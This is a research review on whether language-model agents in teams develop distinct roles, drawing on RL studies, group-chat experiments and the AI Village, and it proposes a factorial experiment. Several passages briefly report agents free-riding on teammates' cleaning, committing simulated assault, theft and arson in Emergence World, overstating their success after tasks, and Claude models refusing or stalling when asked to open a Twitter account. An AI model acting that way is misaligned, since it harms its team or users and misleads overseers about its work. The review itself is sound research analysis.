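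A shared network can still produce different behavior if its inputs differ. In *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) prove that one network can hold the best policy for every agent if each agent's observations include an identity tag. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) tested algorithms on the game Pong without these tags. Most struggled because the shared network couldn't identify which paddle it was controlling. The one exception used past observations to identify its paddle.

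Seeing the other agents can have the same effect as a tag. In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) found that agents sharing one network could learn different behaviors once they could sense each other. Fu and colleagues solved their game with a single policy by letting each agent see what earlier agents had chosen, much as Dochkina's agents saw earlier work when they took turns.

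Frozen agents on one base model resemble these agents, since they too share all their weights.

### When do different roles pay?

Amir and colleagues show that whether agents gain from specializing depends on how the reward combines their efforts. Suppose four agents each have one unit of effort to divide among four jobs. A job's score is the largest effort any one agent puts into it, and the team earns the score of its worst job. If every agent spreads its effort evenly, every job scores 0.25, and so does the team. If each agent takes a different job, the team earns 1. But if a job's score is the average effort of all four agents, the team earns 0.25 either way. In a fundraising campaign, building a donation page is like the first case, because four quarter-finished pages are useless, while writing emails is closer to the second. When Amir and colleagues trained agents on these games, the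 gains from specializing matched the predictions.

Physical bottlenecks matter too. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, trained pairs of agents in 3,200 versions of Overcooked, a game about cooking and delivering soup. They predicted how much faster two generalists would be than one:

$$S = \frac{1}{\sum_i f_i / s_i}$$

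Here f is the share of time a step takes, and s is 2 if both agents can do the step at once and 1 if they can't. If cooking takes half the time and there is only one pot, the speed-up is 1.33. A second pot raises it to 2, so the agents have less reason to divide the steps between them.

The agents received only the task's reward, yet about three-quarters of the pairs specialized. Specialization was more common in kitchens with one pot, narrow passages or longer recipes. In a second experiment, with all kitchens the same size, pairs specialized less when the predicted speed-up was larger (a correlation of −0.67). Pairs also specialized more in larger kitchens, even where generalists should have been faster. Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest that a specialist has less to learn, so agents may settle into specialist roles before they learn a better strategy.

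Other methods encourage roles directly. *ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) gives each agent a learned role that influences its actions, and adds two terms to the training objective to shape those roles. *RODE* (2021) groups the possible actions into clusters. Some methods reward agents for behaving differently from one another. Amir and colleagues point out that such work assumes the task benefits from diversity. If agents trained this way specialize, the added objective may be responsible, much as Project Sid's instruction to keep a subgoal may have made roles last.

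### Seven small language models learn to clean and eat

*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (Mao and Perrault, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to language-model agents. The base models had roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their weights stayed frozen, and training instead adjusted a separate adapter for each agent, a small set of additional weights. The agents chose from a list of feasible actions, such as cleaning a particular patch of dirt, and a conventional program worked out the individual moves. Every agent received the whole team's reward, so an agent that was cleaning gained as much from an apple as the agent that ate it.

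Mao and Perrault compared versions of this system on one base model:

| Version | Cleanup, apples | Overcooked, deliveries | Commons Harvest, apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu, no training | 0 | 0.2 | 77 |
| Menu, one shared adapter | 0.1 | 2.3 | 90 |
| Menu, separate adapters | 93 | 6.8 | 96 |
| Free-form commands, separate adapters | 60 | 0 | 92 |

The shared adapter did almost as well as separate ones in Commons Harvest, where agents pick apples that regrow and nobody has to clean, but it nearly always failed in Cleanup. During training in Cleanup, the team sometimes collected about 55 apples, but the number soon fell because the agents all behaved alike.

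With separate adapters, the seven agents in Cleanup became three eaters, three cleaners that ate nothing and one helper that hardly moved. No prompt had given them these roles. But separate adapters weren't enough to produce such roles. With free-form commands, all seven agents ate apples, and the one that ate most changed from episode to episode.

The prompts that Mao and Perrault print include each agent's number. If the agents with the shared adapter saw their numbers too, they had the kind of identity tag that Terry and colleagues describe. One adapter could then in principle have produced both cleaners and eaters, but the tags weren't enough to make this happen in training.

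These comparisons used one training run per version, and Mao and Perrault checked the division into eaters and cleaners in only one run. They report 57 to 60 apples for each of the three eaters, or over 170 in total, but the team's average was about 93. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the division of roles is more credible than the exact counts.

#### What happens when each agent works alone?

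In the Overcooked layout in the table, each agent could reach everything it needed to make soup. Loading onions made up 69% of one agent's choices, and that agent also did the later steps. Waiting made up 72% of the other agent's choices, and the two never handed each other anything. Someone who saw only the total of 6.8 deliveries might have assumed they were cooperating.

Mao and Perrault then ran each agent alone. The busy one delivered 4 soups and the one that usually waited delivered 2, so both had learned the whole job. The pair delivered more than the busy agent did alone, so the other may have contributed something, even though Mao and Perrault describe the two as a worker and an idler. It would also help to know whether the idler waited much less when it was alone, because that would mean its partner's presence was partly responsible for its role.

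In another layout, one side of the kitchen had the ingredients and the other had the pots and the serving window. The trained pair averaged 7.6 deliveries. Each agent alone delivered none, because no agent could make soup alone in that kitchen. An untrained pair also delivered nothing, which is better evidence that the trained pair had learned to cooperate. Even so, the layout determined which agent did which job.

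Mao and Perrault report no solo test for Cleanup. A trained cleaner might well keep cleaning when alone, since training built the behavior into its adapter. The role could still have arisen in response to the other agents, because the agent learned to clean in a team where others were eating. For agents that learn, a solo test after training can show whether the role still depends on the others, but not whether it came from them.

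### A task with the roles built in

The socialized-learning study by Akin and colleagues also trained adapters through reward, but it assigned its agents the roles of Planner and Builder. In addition, the agents learned by imitating their partner's successful actions and by earning reward for helpful messages. The divergence between their actions was 0.85 with this social learning and about 0.6 without it.

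A small change in behavior could produce this seemingly large difference. The index uses only three kinds of action: handling objects, communicating and waiting. If the Planner, which couldn't handle objects, only communicated, and the Builder never waited, the index would be 0.61 when the Builder spent 20% of its actions communicating and 0.85 when it spent 5%. Social learning may therefore have made the Builder communicate less without changing who did what. Akin and colleagues say that agents limited to text had the lowest index because the Builder had to ask more questions.

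### What carries over to agents with frozen weights?

Incentives can influence frozen agents too, if the agents notice them. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, had five copies of one language model play a harder version of Cleanup, in which they had to discover which tools removed which kinds of waste. The agents played five rounds on the same map and kept notes between rounds. They could see others nearby but couldn't talk to them. To measure how widely they shared the cleaning, Guo and colleagues calculated the effective number of cleaners:

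$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

where s is each agent's share of the cleaning. Five equal cleaners score 5. If one agent does 60% and the others 10% each, the score is 2.5.

The effective number fell over the rounds for seven of the eight models. For Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, total cleaning and rewards stayed high, which suggests specialization. GPT-6-Sol and three other models cleaned less and earned less in later rounds, which looks more like free-riding. One agent wrote in its notes that it could rely on the others' cleaning and focus on harvesting. These agents earned reward only for their own apples, so agents with a shared goal would have less reason to leave the cleaning to others. The effective number also doesn't show whether the same agents cleaned in every round.

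Fu and colleagues' agents needed a chance difference to break symmetry and start moving apart, and frozen copies of one model also need some difference in their contexts or random draws. In reinforcement learning, reward can enlarge a tiny difference over thousands of updates until it becomes a fixed habit. Frozen agents' weights can't diverge, however, so an early difference can develop into a role only through notes, chat or unfinished work. Mieczkowski and colleagues' suggestion that specialists have less to learn also applies less directly, because a frozen model may already know how to do every job.

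The solo test is easier to interpret for frozen agents, because researchers can erase what an agent has learned by giving it a blank memory file. They could run the emailer alone twice, once with its notes and once with a blank file. If it writes emails only when it has the notes, the notes sustain the role. If it writes them in both runs, its prompt, tools or base model more likely explains the role.

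## Do roles come from interaction or from prompts?

Almost all of the agents' social behavior disappeared in El Kandoussi's solo test, one of twelve conditions. Several of the others give a better idea of what the models and the prompt contributed.

### Seven models in a group chat

The agents discussed a fictional project, usually a food delivery app with a budget of €50,000 and a three-month deadline. Each agent's system prompt had two lines and assigned no role. The first line gave the agent a neutral name, such as Agent-A, and stated that it was in a group chat. The second listed the other agents.

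The two language models that served as coders checked each of the 13,786 messages from 208 runs for five features: being a short reply without content, commenting on the conversation, giving a task to another agent by name, agreeing with another agent by name, and mentioning at least two specific technologies. An agent's profile is the share of its messages with each feature. El Kandoussi averaged the cosine similarity between the profiles in each group, where 1 means that all the agents had the same mix of features.

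| Condition | Runs | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, neutral names | 21 | 0.56 |
| Eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B, neutral names | 21 | 0.85 |
| Different models, real model names | 21 | 0.77 |
| Different models, no list of peers | 15 | 0.56 |
| Different models, no name for the agent itself | 15 | 0.68 |
| Different models, empty system prompt | 15 | 0.89 |

The other six conditions either isolated the agents or changed details such as the speaking order, the language of the brief and the temperature.

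Base models clearly matter here, because the mixed and homogeneous groups had the same kind of prompt. In the baseline runs, all five features also differed between models by more than chance would produce. If chance had decided who led and who agreed in each chat, these differences should have largely averaged out over 21 runs. The differences suggest that the models have stable tendencies, or perhaps that their usual places in the speaking order had an effect.

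The copies of Llama may not have differed from one another. An agent wrote only about 11 messages per run, so even identical agents would have somewhat different profiles. For example, if every agent named technologies in 40% of its messages and showed each of the other features in 15%, the average similarity over 11 messages would be roughly 0.8.

The prompt mattered nearly as much as the mix of models. When the agents saw names like GPT-OSS 120B instead of Agent-B, their similarity rose from 0.56 to 0.77, about 70% of the way to the level in homogeneous groups. All the models mentioned technologies more often, and they led and agreed less. Model names reveal the company and sometimes the model's size, and El Kandoussi couldn't tell which made the difference.

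Removing the list of peers from the prompt changed nothing, presumably because the agents could see from the chat who else was there. Agents became slightly more alike when the prompt left out their own names, but 15 runs were too few to tell whether the difference between 0.68 and 0.56 was real. Only the empty prompt made the different models as similar to each other as copies of one model.

Some of that convergence may come from the coding scheme. Suppose one agent assigns tasks by name in 30% of its messages, another agrees with someone by name in 30%, and both mention technologies in 30%. Their similarity is 0.5. If both stop using names, only the technologies remain and their similarity rises to 1. An empty prompt gives agents no names to use, so their measured similarity may have risen simply because they stopped addressing one another by name.

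#### How the groups responded to a crashed agent

El Kandoussi added an eighth model to the mixed groups, a version of DeepSeek R1 that the hosting company had retired. Each time its turn came, the chat received an error notice. The coders found 166 responses to these errors across nine of the twelve conditions.

In the baseline condition, agents responded to the crash notice only 13 times, in 6 of the 21 runs. They noted that the agent was missing eight times, took over its work twice, and gave its work to others three times. Agents responded 0.6 times per run in the baseline, 2.4 times when they saw real model names, and 3.5 times when El Kandoussi shuffled the speaking order. The last two conditions account for about three-quarters of all responses. Real names made it easier to refer to the crashed model. The effect of shuffling suggests that a response depends partly on who speaks soon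 after the notice.

Some responses had little to do with covering for a colleague. Llama 4 Scout thanked another agent for the warning about the retired model and promised to check the recommended alternatives. Llama 4 Maverick offered to help find replacements for DeepSeek and for Kimi K2, which also had technical trouble. These agents treated the crashed agent as a broken component of the project. They might have replied the same way to a recording of the notice, with no other agent present.

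### Does isolation prove emergence?

In the groups, 64.3% of messages had at least one of the five features. When the same models worked alone, 4.2% did, and four of the features never appeared. El Kandoussi takes this as confirmation that the profiles are not the models' defaults.

The coding rules made most of this result inevitable. A message counts as leading only if it gives a task to another agent by name, and as agreement only if it names the agent it agrees with, so a lone agent can do neither. It also has no conversation to comment on and little reason to write "Got it." The lack of these behaviors in lone agents therefore doesn't show that interaction created them, because an agent could already tend to lead or agree but be unable to show it without others present.

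Naming technologies is different, because a lone agent can do it too. It fell from 39% of messages in groups to 4% when agents worked alone, so the groups did change what the models wrote. But a change in the average doesn't show that the agents came to differ from one another, as specialization requires. All seven models might have mentioned more technologies because they were reading messages full of them. The similarity score can't settle this either, because when only one feature is left, any two agents that show it at all have a similarity of exactly 1.

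A fairer test would use a task that an agent can do both alone and in a group, such as choosing which part of the project to work on first. Even that test would show only what the agents talked about, not what work they completed.

### What happens when researchers delete the roles?

If interaction were enough to divide the work, a team should still divide it without role prompts. *Beyond Division of Labor* tested this with teams of three copies of one model, which took turns on competition mathematics problems. In the version with roles, a Planner broke the problem down, an Executor solved it, and a Reviewer decided whether to submit the answer. In the version without roles, all three copies received the same instruction to continue the work together, and each was told its place in the order and shown everything the others had written.

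The new prompt dropped the rule that the Planner must not solve the problem and asked every agent for its best answer. The teams then mostly stopped dividing the work, and every agent gave its own final answer in at least 84.6% of first rounds. The Planner answered in 89–98% of first rounds, depending on the model, up from 0–18% with the original prompt, while the Executor answered at least 90% of the time with both prompts. Much of the original division of labor therefore depended on the rule against the Planner solving the problem.

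A fixed turn order and access to one another's work didn't lead these agents to specialize, but they had little to gain from it. The roles hadn't improved the first answer a team submitted. Accuracy without roles was the same for Gemma 4, about the same for Llama 3.3, and five percentage points higher for GPT-OSS. Each copy could solve a problem alone about as well as the team could. A campaign with a page to build and emails to write has more work to divide.

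The roles did affect how well teams recovered from a wrong answer. An evaluator that knew the solution gave hints only when a team submitted an answer. Gemma teams with roles corrected 22% of their failures, compared with 61% for teams without roles. The main obstacle was the Reviewer, which often withheld approval, so teams with roles submitted 1.3 answers per failed problem, compared with 3.2 for teams without them. In a follow-up on 400 problems, the researchers kept the role prompts but submitted the answer every round, and the correction rate rose from 20% to 61%. A role prompt can therefore affect a team's results by giving one agent a veto, even if dividing the work doesn't help.

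### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl added instructions instead of deleting them. In the number-guessing game, suppose the ten agents' guesses have to add up to 203. If all ten guess 20, the sum is too low, and if all ten guess 21, it is too high. One solution is for seven to guess 20 and three to guess 21, but no agent can see the others' guesses.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first explained the game and recommended guessing the middle of the remaining range each time. The second added a different persona for each agent. The third kept the personas and told agents to think about what the others might guess.

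To detect roles, Riedl checked whether knowing which agent made a guess helped predict how far the guess was from an equal share of the target. This helped in more groups with personas than without, and in still more with the third prompt, the only one that also led agents to complement one another. However, success rates didn't differ significantly between the prompts.

It is hard to credit interaction alone for complementary roles under the third prompt, because that prompt instructed agents to "consider what roles other agents might be playing" and to adjust their guesses to complement the group. Agents that did so were following instructions, but they also depended on interaction, since they had to infer what the rest of the group was doing from the feedback "too high" and "too low".

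Riedl's design leaves out a fourth prompt with the instruction to think about the other agents but no personas. If agents given that prompt coordinated as well as agents given both, the personas would be unnecessary. Riedl expects the personas to matter because they create small differences between agents, which then develop into stable roles as the agents think about one another.

A positive test for emergence also doesn't show that a group has roles. One of Riedl's tests measures whether two agents' current guesses together predict their next guesses better than either does alone. The result was significant in 37% of groups with the plain prompt, 44% with personas, and only 18% with the third prompt, whose groups had the clearest roles.

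People playing this game develop roles without any such hint. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares language models with human players from an earlier experiment. In groups of 10 to 17 people who learned the exact size of their error, 19% of players kept the same number for a whole game. That made the task easier for everyone else, because fewer people were changing the total at once. No agent kept the same number for a whole game under any of the conditions tested.

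The agents also overcorrected. When a group was 20 too high, people lowered their total by about 15 on average, while agents lowered theirs by about 28. Groups that mixed several base models switched numbers about as much as the others. The models, which included Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were old by late 2026, so newer ones may do better. For these models, neither repeated interaction nor mixing models was enough to produce a role that many people found for themselves.

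### What happens when researchers cut off contact?

In the oldest of these experiments, reported in *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) placed ten agents on an empty 50-by-50 grid. All ran on Llama 2, a small model from 2023, and at first they differed only in name and position. In each of 100 steps, every agent wrote a message to anyone within five squares, summarized its situation in its memory, and moved or stayed put.

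Takata and colleagues gave the agents a personality questionnaire before and after they interacted. Nine of the ten had the same personality type at the start, but by the end the group had five types. Some seemed like leaders and others like followers, which the researchers saw as a sign that the agents may have taken on different roles.

In ten control runs where no messages got through, the agents ended up with fewer types than in runs with contact, so contact did add variety. But the most common type at the end was the same with or without messages, and it was not the type that nearly all the agents had started with. Writing and rereading their own notes for a hundred steps seems to have changed the agents' answers even without messages from other agents.

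The agents had no goal to divide among themselves, so they invented one, spreading the idea of a hidden treasure through their messages although the grid contained nothing. By the last step, one agent had recorded in its memory that it would investigate a pattern in the trees while another examined a design near the center. These declared roles emerged without any assignment, but the work they described didn't exist.

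In the AI Village's gaming contest, by contrast, contact between agents reduced variety. Seven agents took part, and the message that set their goal, reproduced in AI Digest's *Complete as many games as you can in a week!* (2025), promised victory to the single most impressive player. Binksmith's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave up on four games and then followed Claude Opus 4 to the number puzzle 2048. Grok 4 briefly copied GPT-5 by playing Minesweeper.

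Not every agent copied the others, even with the chat on. GPT-5 picked Minesweeper within a minute and stayed with it all week, and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried more than 19 games. o3 spent nearly the whole contest searching for a spreadsheet that probably never existed, because its memory file still contained old tasks.

In the rerun without a shared chat, agents kept to their first game, but Tekofsky doesn't tally which agents played which games, so the size of the effect is unknown. The agents were also competing, so the results can't show whether agents with a shared goal would divide up a set of games. AI Digest could test that by asking the agents to complete as many different games as possible as a group, once with the chat and once without.

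Contact between agents seems to have increased variety in Project Sid and reduced it here, so an experiment on roles needs a shared goal and more than one possible job.

### A design that would separate the causes

El Kandoussi varied the models, the prompt and the presence of peers, but mostly one at a time. No condition put copies of one model in isolation, for instance, or gave them an empty prompt. A factorial experiment would run every combination. In the fundraising campaign, three agents could work for several days under these conditions:

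- Base models: three copies of one model, or three different models.
- Prompt: one neutral prompt for all, or three personas that don't mention an occupation.
- Peers: live colleagues, or none.
- Memory: a memory file that carries over from day to day, or one that starts blank each morning.

This makes sixteen combinations. The outcome would be the mutual-information index for all days together, calculated from logged actions and corrected for chance.

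Each agent would work alone on a separate copy of the campaign. The researchers would then combine the results of three agents in one table, as if they had been a team. If these agents score high on specialization, their individual habits are enough to make them look as if they had agreed to divide the work.

A lone agent might do all three jobs only because nobody else will. To limit this problem, the campaign should be too large for one agent to finish, and every agent should have the same amount of time. The researchers should also record which job each agent chooses first each day, before it has time to move on to another.

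#### The replay control

Live teammates give an agent information and react to what it does. Researchers could separate these effects by recording a live group and replaying the recording to new agents.

Suppose that in the recording, agent 1 built the page, agent 2 wrote posts and agent 3 wrote emails. A new agent takes agent 1's place. It reads the messages of agents 2 and 3 at the times they originally appeared, and it sees the files they had produced by then. It can reply, but its replies don't change the recording. The researchers repeat this with new agents in the other two places, then compare the three new agents, which have had no contact with one another.

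If the newcomer starts writing posts just before the recorded agent 2 does, agent 2 will still write its posts, whereas a live agent might have noticed and switched to another task. The difference between live and replayed groups therefore measures the effect of the agents' adjustments to one another.

With the replay, peers can be live, recorded or absent, and the number of combinations rises to 24. Each comparison below keeps the other conditions the same:

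| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Different models minus copies | The effect of differences between base models |
| Personas minus neutral prompt | The effect of the personas |
| Lasting memory minus blank memory | The effect of an agent's own notes from earlier days |
| Live peers minus no peers | The whole effect of having colleagues |
| Replay minus no peers | The effect of seeing what others do |
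| Live peers minus replay | The effect of colleagues reacting to the agent |

Newcomers might score high in the replay by fitting into the recorded group's division of work, even if they couldn't have created it themselves. Messages in the recording may also reveal the role directly, for example if agent 3 thanks agent 1 for the page. Researchers would have to remove such messages or choose recordings without them.

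The recordings should also differ in which job is missing. If nobody writes posts in one recording and nobody writes emails in another, an agent that fills gaps will write posts in the first and emails in the second. An agent whose choices vary only because it has read extra text will not reliably choose the missing job.

#### Why there may be no single percentage

The causes can overlap. Here are some invented scores for groups with neutral prompts and lasting memory:

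| | No peers | Live peers |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Different models | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Interacting with colleagues raises the copies' specialization score by 0.40, but raises the different models' score by only 0.20 because they already tend to choose different jobs when alone. If we start with isolated copies and add colleagues first, interaction accounts for 0.40 of the total increase and model differences for 0.05. If we add model differences first, they account for 0.25 and interaction for 0.20. Both calculations are correct, so there is no single answer here to how much of the specialization comes from interaction. The researchers would do better to report all four scores, for copies and different models, each with and without colleagues.

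Roles can also depend on a prompt and interaction together. An instruction to complement the group, like the one in Riedl's third prompt, should have no effect on an agent without a group. Its effect would appear only as a difference between the live and solitary conditions, and could not be attributed to the prompt or the interaction alone.

#### How many groups would it take?

The researchers should run each combination many times, moving the models, personas and names between the three places in the turn order. Otherwise, a job that falls to whoever goes first could be mistaken for a particular model's specialty.

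Experiments on this question should count each group as one observation, however many messages it produces. Alisch and colleagues needed more than five runs of their social-media world to detect that some pairs of agents kept re-forming. It would also be useful to swap memories between agents, as they did, once the groups have settled into roles. The swaps would need a variety of donors, though, since all twenty of theirs used the same one, an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona.

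Twenty groups for each of the 24 combinations would make 480 groups. El Kandoussi's 208 runs cost about $300, including the coding, but those agents only chatted. Agents that use tools for several days would cost far more.

A relatively inexpensive first experiment could use 60 groups of agents, all copies of one model with neutral prompts and lasting memory. Agents would work with live peers in 20 groups, read a recording of peers' work in another 20, and work alone in the rest. Because the agents would share a model and have no assigned personas, neither factor could explain a division of labor. If the agents with live peers divided the work and the solitary agents didn't, the difference would have to come from the peers. The groups with recordings would show whether reading about peers was enough to produce it.

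## How much of the sorting comes from differences between base models?

Most real groups include more than one base model. El Kandoussi's mixed-model chats suggest that different base models at least talk differently. It is less clear whether they also take on different roles.

If a Claude model ends up writing all of a campaign's posts, the log may not show why. The model may be better at writing posts than the other agents are. It may tend to pick posts when it has a choice, whether or not it writes them well. Or the other agents may leave the posts to it because they expect a Claude model to be good at them.

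### Comparative advantage

Agent A can make 6 posts or 3 images an hour. Agent B can make 2 posts or 2 images. A is faster at both, but it still pays to give B a specialty:

| How they spend an hour | Posts | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Both split their time evenly | 4 | 2.5 |
| B makes only images, A fills the gap | 5 | 2.5 |
| B makes only posts, A fills the gap | 3 | 2.5 |

In the second row, B makes 2 images. A spends ten minutes on the remaining half image and the other fifty on 5 posts. The pair gains a post because A gives up two posts to make an image, while B gives up only one. Economists say that B has a comparative advantage in images, even though A makes them faster.

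The third row shows that specializing the wrong way is worse than not specializing at all.

A difference in speed alone gives agents no reason to specialize. If B made 2 posts or 1 image an hour, each agent would give up two posts to make an image, so it wouldn't matter which one made the images. This may have been true of part of the AI Village's first charity campaign, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more capable than the other agents at most things.

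### Do agents know what they are good at?

To sort themselves this way, agents have to judge correctly how their own trade-offs compare with their colleagues'. Overconfidence does no harm if it inflates all of an agent's estimates in the same proportion. If B estimates that it can make 4 posts or 4 images an hour, it still concludes that each image takes the place of one post. But if it estimates that it can make 6 posts or 2 images, each image seems to take the place of three posts, and the pair will end up in the third row.

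Models are mostly overconfident across the board, which is mildly good news. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 coding tasks before they tried. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't.

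Comparing confidence between agents is riskier. *MarketBench* (2026) tested six models on 93 software tasks. Their success rates ranged only from 75.3% to 80.6%, but the rates they predicted ranged from 61.4% to 92.9%. If a group gave each task to its most confident member, the assignments would mostly reflect differences in confidence rather than ability. The group would favor Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which was sharply overconfident, over GPT-5.2, which was underconfident but solved the most tasks in a subset of 50.

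Perfect sorting would not have helped much there either. GPT-5.2 alone solved 37 of the 50 tasks, and choosing the best model for each task would have raised that to 42. Some of that gain is probably luck, since several attempts by one model would also solve a few tasks that a single attempt missed.

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models could learn their strengths from experience by offering them nine coding contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The models could see how their earlier contracts had turned out. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of them, which was the right number, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. But the models that earned more did so mainly by declining more work, and became only slightly better at choosing which work to decline. In a team, agents that learned this way would become cautious before they became specialized.

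Agents can overestimate their success even after finishing the work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Gemini agents that had completed their tasks estimated their success rate at 77%, but it was 22%.

Training can improve models' judgments of their own abilities. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had small models decide whether to solve a problem or hand it to a stronger system. On a scale where 1 is perfect, four Qwen3 models' decisions on mathematics problems scored about 0.5 before training and 0.75 to 0.80 after reinforcement learning. Agents with frozen weights would need this training before the campaign.

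Models may also have fewer distinctive strengths to know about than one would expect. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' predictions about themselves with their behavior in nine evaluations. On the capability test, the models largely found the same subjects hard, and only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model. When each model saw the exact questions and predicted its own success, its predictions correlated at 0.43 with its results. The average of what *other* models predicted about themselves correlated at 0.62. Averaging removes noise, which gives the other models' predictions an unfair advantage, but a model with real knowledge of its own abilities should offset some of that advantage.

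If the same tasks are hard for different models, the models face similar trade-offs, and comparative advantage gives little reason to specialize. But test subjects cover only a narrow range of work. Making an image and negotiating with a venue differ much more than chemistry and physics do.

### Do models prefer different jobs?

Preferences would sort agents into different roles only if they differed between agents. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the ones they chose. The models had stable preferences, but they agreed with one another on several kinds of choice. For example, they preferred technical occupations to real estate, and explaining concepts to giving relationship advice. They also chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing, than when it was creative.

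Agents in a mixed team with these preferences would tend to choose the technical work, leaving no one to do the donor spreadsheet. Preferences also became stronger and more coherent in more capable models, so the problem may be no smaller in newer models.

A preference may come from an agent's persona rather than its base model. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found a direction in the internal activity of two models that predicted which of two tasks they would choose. Pushing the activity along that direction changed the choice. Only some of this preference information carried over when the researchers gave the models different personas. An agent whose notes have given it the persona of a keen publicist might therefore prefer publicity largely because of those notes rather than its weights.

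### What do agents expect of one another?

Expectations can lead agents to take different roles even when their abilities don't differ, provided the agents know which model each of them is. Agents in the Village know this because they go by the names of their models.

Models associate those names with reputations. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models to guess which model had written a text, and in their reasoning the models often placed GPT, Claude and Gemini in a top tier and played down other families. Agents in teams can also form opinions of their colleagues. *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) reports that agents from five model families generalized from one good trait to a good overall opinion in 94% to 98% of cases. The language model used as the evaluator may have been too quick to find stereotypical thinking, since it found it in at least 99% of cases for every family.

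The Village has one recorded case of an agent assessing another's strengths. According to AI Digest's *GPT-4o*, o1 credited GPT-4o with deep reasoning and good text analysis, which could describe almost any language model. o1 also noted that GPT-4o tended to hang during long tasks, which was accurate because GPT-4o kept pausing itself.

A later vote had even less to do with ability. When asked to elect a leader, the agents all chose DeepSeek, the only one that couldn't see images or use a graphical interface. In *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Tekofsky recalls that some agents voted for DeepSeek because it already had the most votes. It became leader because the agents expected each other to vote for it, and any other agent with an early lead might have won instead.

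### Model families in the AI Village

Village staff see lasting differences between model families. Tekofsky compared the two charity campaigns and called Sonnet "The Marketing Genius" and the GPTs "Social Media Washouts", but fading human interest could explain much of that contrast.

Two Gemini models made similar mistakes a year apart, which suggests a family trait. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro decided that software bugs had trapped it and published a plea for help, when it was mostly failing to click buttons. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that agents were repeating themselves on some message boards and noted which discussions to skip. When it later compressed its memory, it turned this sensible note into a warning that the discussions could cause "context collapse". But the trait appeared through each agent's notes, and an agent that avoids discussions or gives up on its email will end up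 doing different work.

In another example, from Tekofsky's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village*, GPT-5 joined after o3 had spent weeks on a spreadsheet with 856 rows, and began its first goal by creating a spreadsheet. GPT-5 had no notes of its own, so this is better evidence that the habit comes from the model than a habit that builds up over months would be. But it had also just joined a group full of spreadsheets, so it may have picked up the habit there.

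In one informal test, models with no notes or memories had to open a Twitter account. The Claude models refused or got stuck on a check meant to keep out bots, while GPT-5 kept going. The result suggests that GPT would be more likely to run the Village's Twitter account, which fits poorly with the idea that Claude took up Twitter because of a built-in inclination. However, opening an account is only a small part of marketing, and the interview doesn't list which Claude models took part.

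#### Counting instead of telling stories

Tekofsky's *The AI Village in Numbers* compares the chat messages of the Village's first 12 models. OpenAI's models led on several measures of style, with GPT-4o the most cheerful, o3 the richest in vocabulary, and GPT-5 the most formal. Anthropic's models got the most done. Sonnet 3.7 ran most of the fundraiser, and Claude Opus 4 set up much of the event.

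Tekofsky points out that half of the models came from OpenAI, so the company had a 12.5% chance of leading on any three given measures by luck. The comparison covered more than three measures, which made a chance lead on three of them more likely. The models also had anywhere from 2 to 286 hours to achieve anything. Only four had more than 200 hours, and two of those were Claude models. Tekofsky attributes differences in chattiness mainly to the speed of the companies' services and to the scaffold.

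None of these numbers measure division of labor, because they count words and not tasks.

#### Who is telling the story?

The people and models who describe the Village know which agent is which, so they may see what they expect. AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader*, about a later goal in 2026, describes the agents in familiar roles, with GPT and Opus getting to work, Gemini distracted, and Kimi cheering the others on. The account may be accurate, but a reader can't tell how much the writer's expectations shaped it.

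AI Digest's profile of GPT-4o describes it as an earnest helper that settled into supporting roles. The profile was written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a competitor's model. It also describes GPT-4o as continuing until day 190, although GPT-4o was in the Village for 12 days.

If raters who couldn't see the agents' names grouped them by the work they did, and the groups matched the model families, that would show that the families work differently and don't just have different reputations.

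### One population, five worlds

The largest recent comparison of single-model and mixed groups is *Emergence World*, in which Akkil and colleagues ran five simulated towns for 15 days. Each had the same ten characters, rules and starting resources. Four towns ran on one model each, and the fifth mixed all four models. Agents could die if they ran out of energy. The percentages below are the share of an agent's actions that were assaults, thefts or arson:

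| Model | Survivors in its own town | Violations in its own town | Violations in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The mixed town ended with three survivors. Akkil and colleagues show one representative run per town and report that repeated runs followed the same broad pattern.

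The single-model towns differed so much that the base model must have mattered a great deal. Its effect on any one agent is harder to estimate, because each agent in the Grok town also had nine Grok neighbors.

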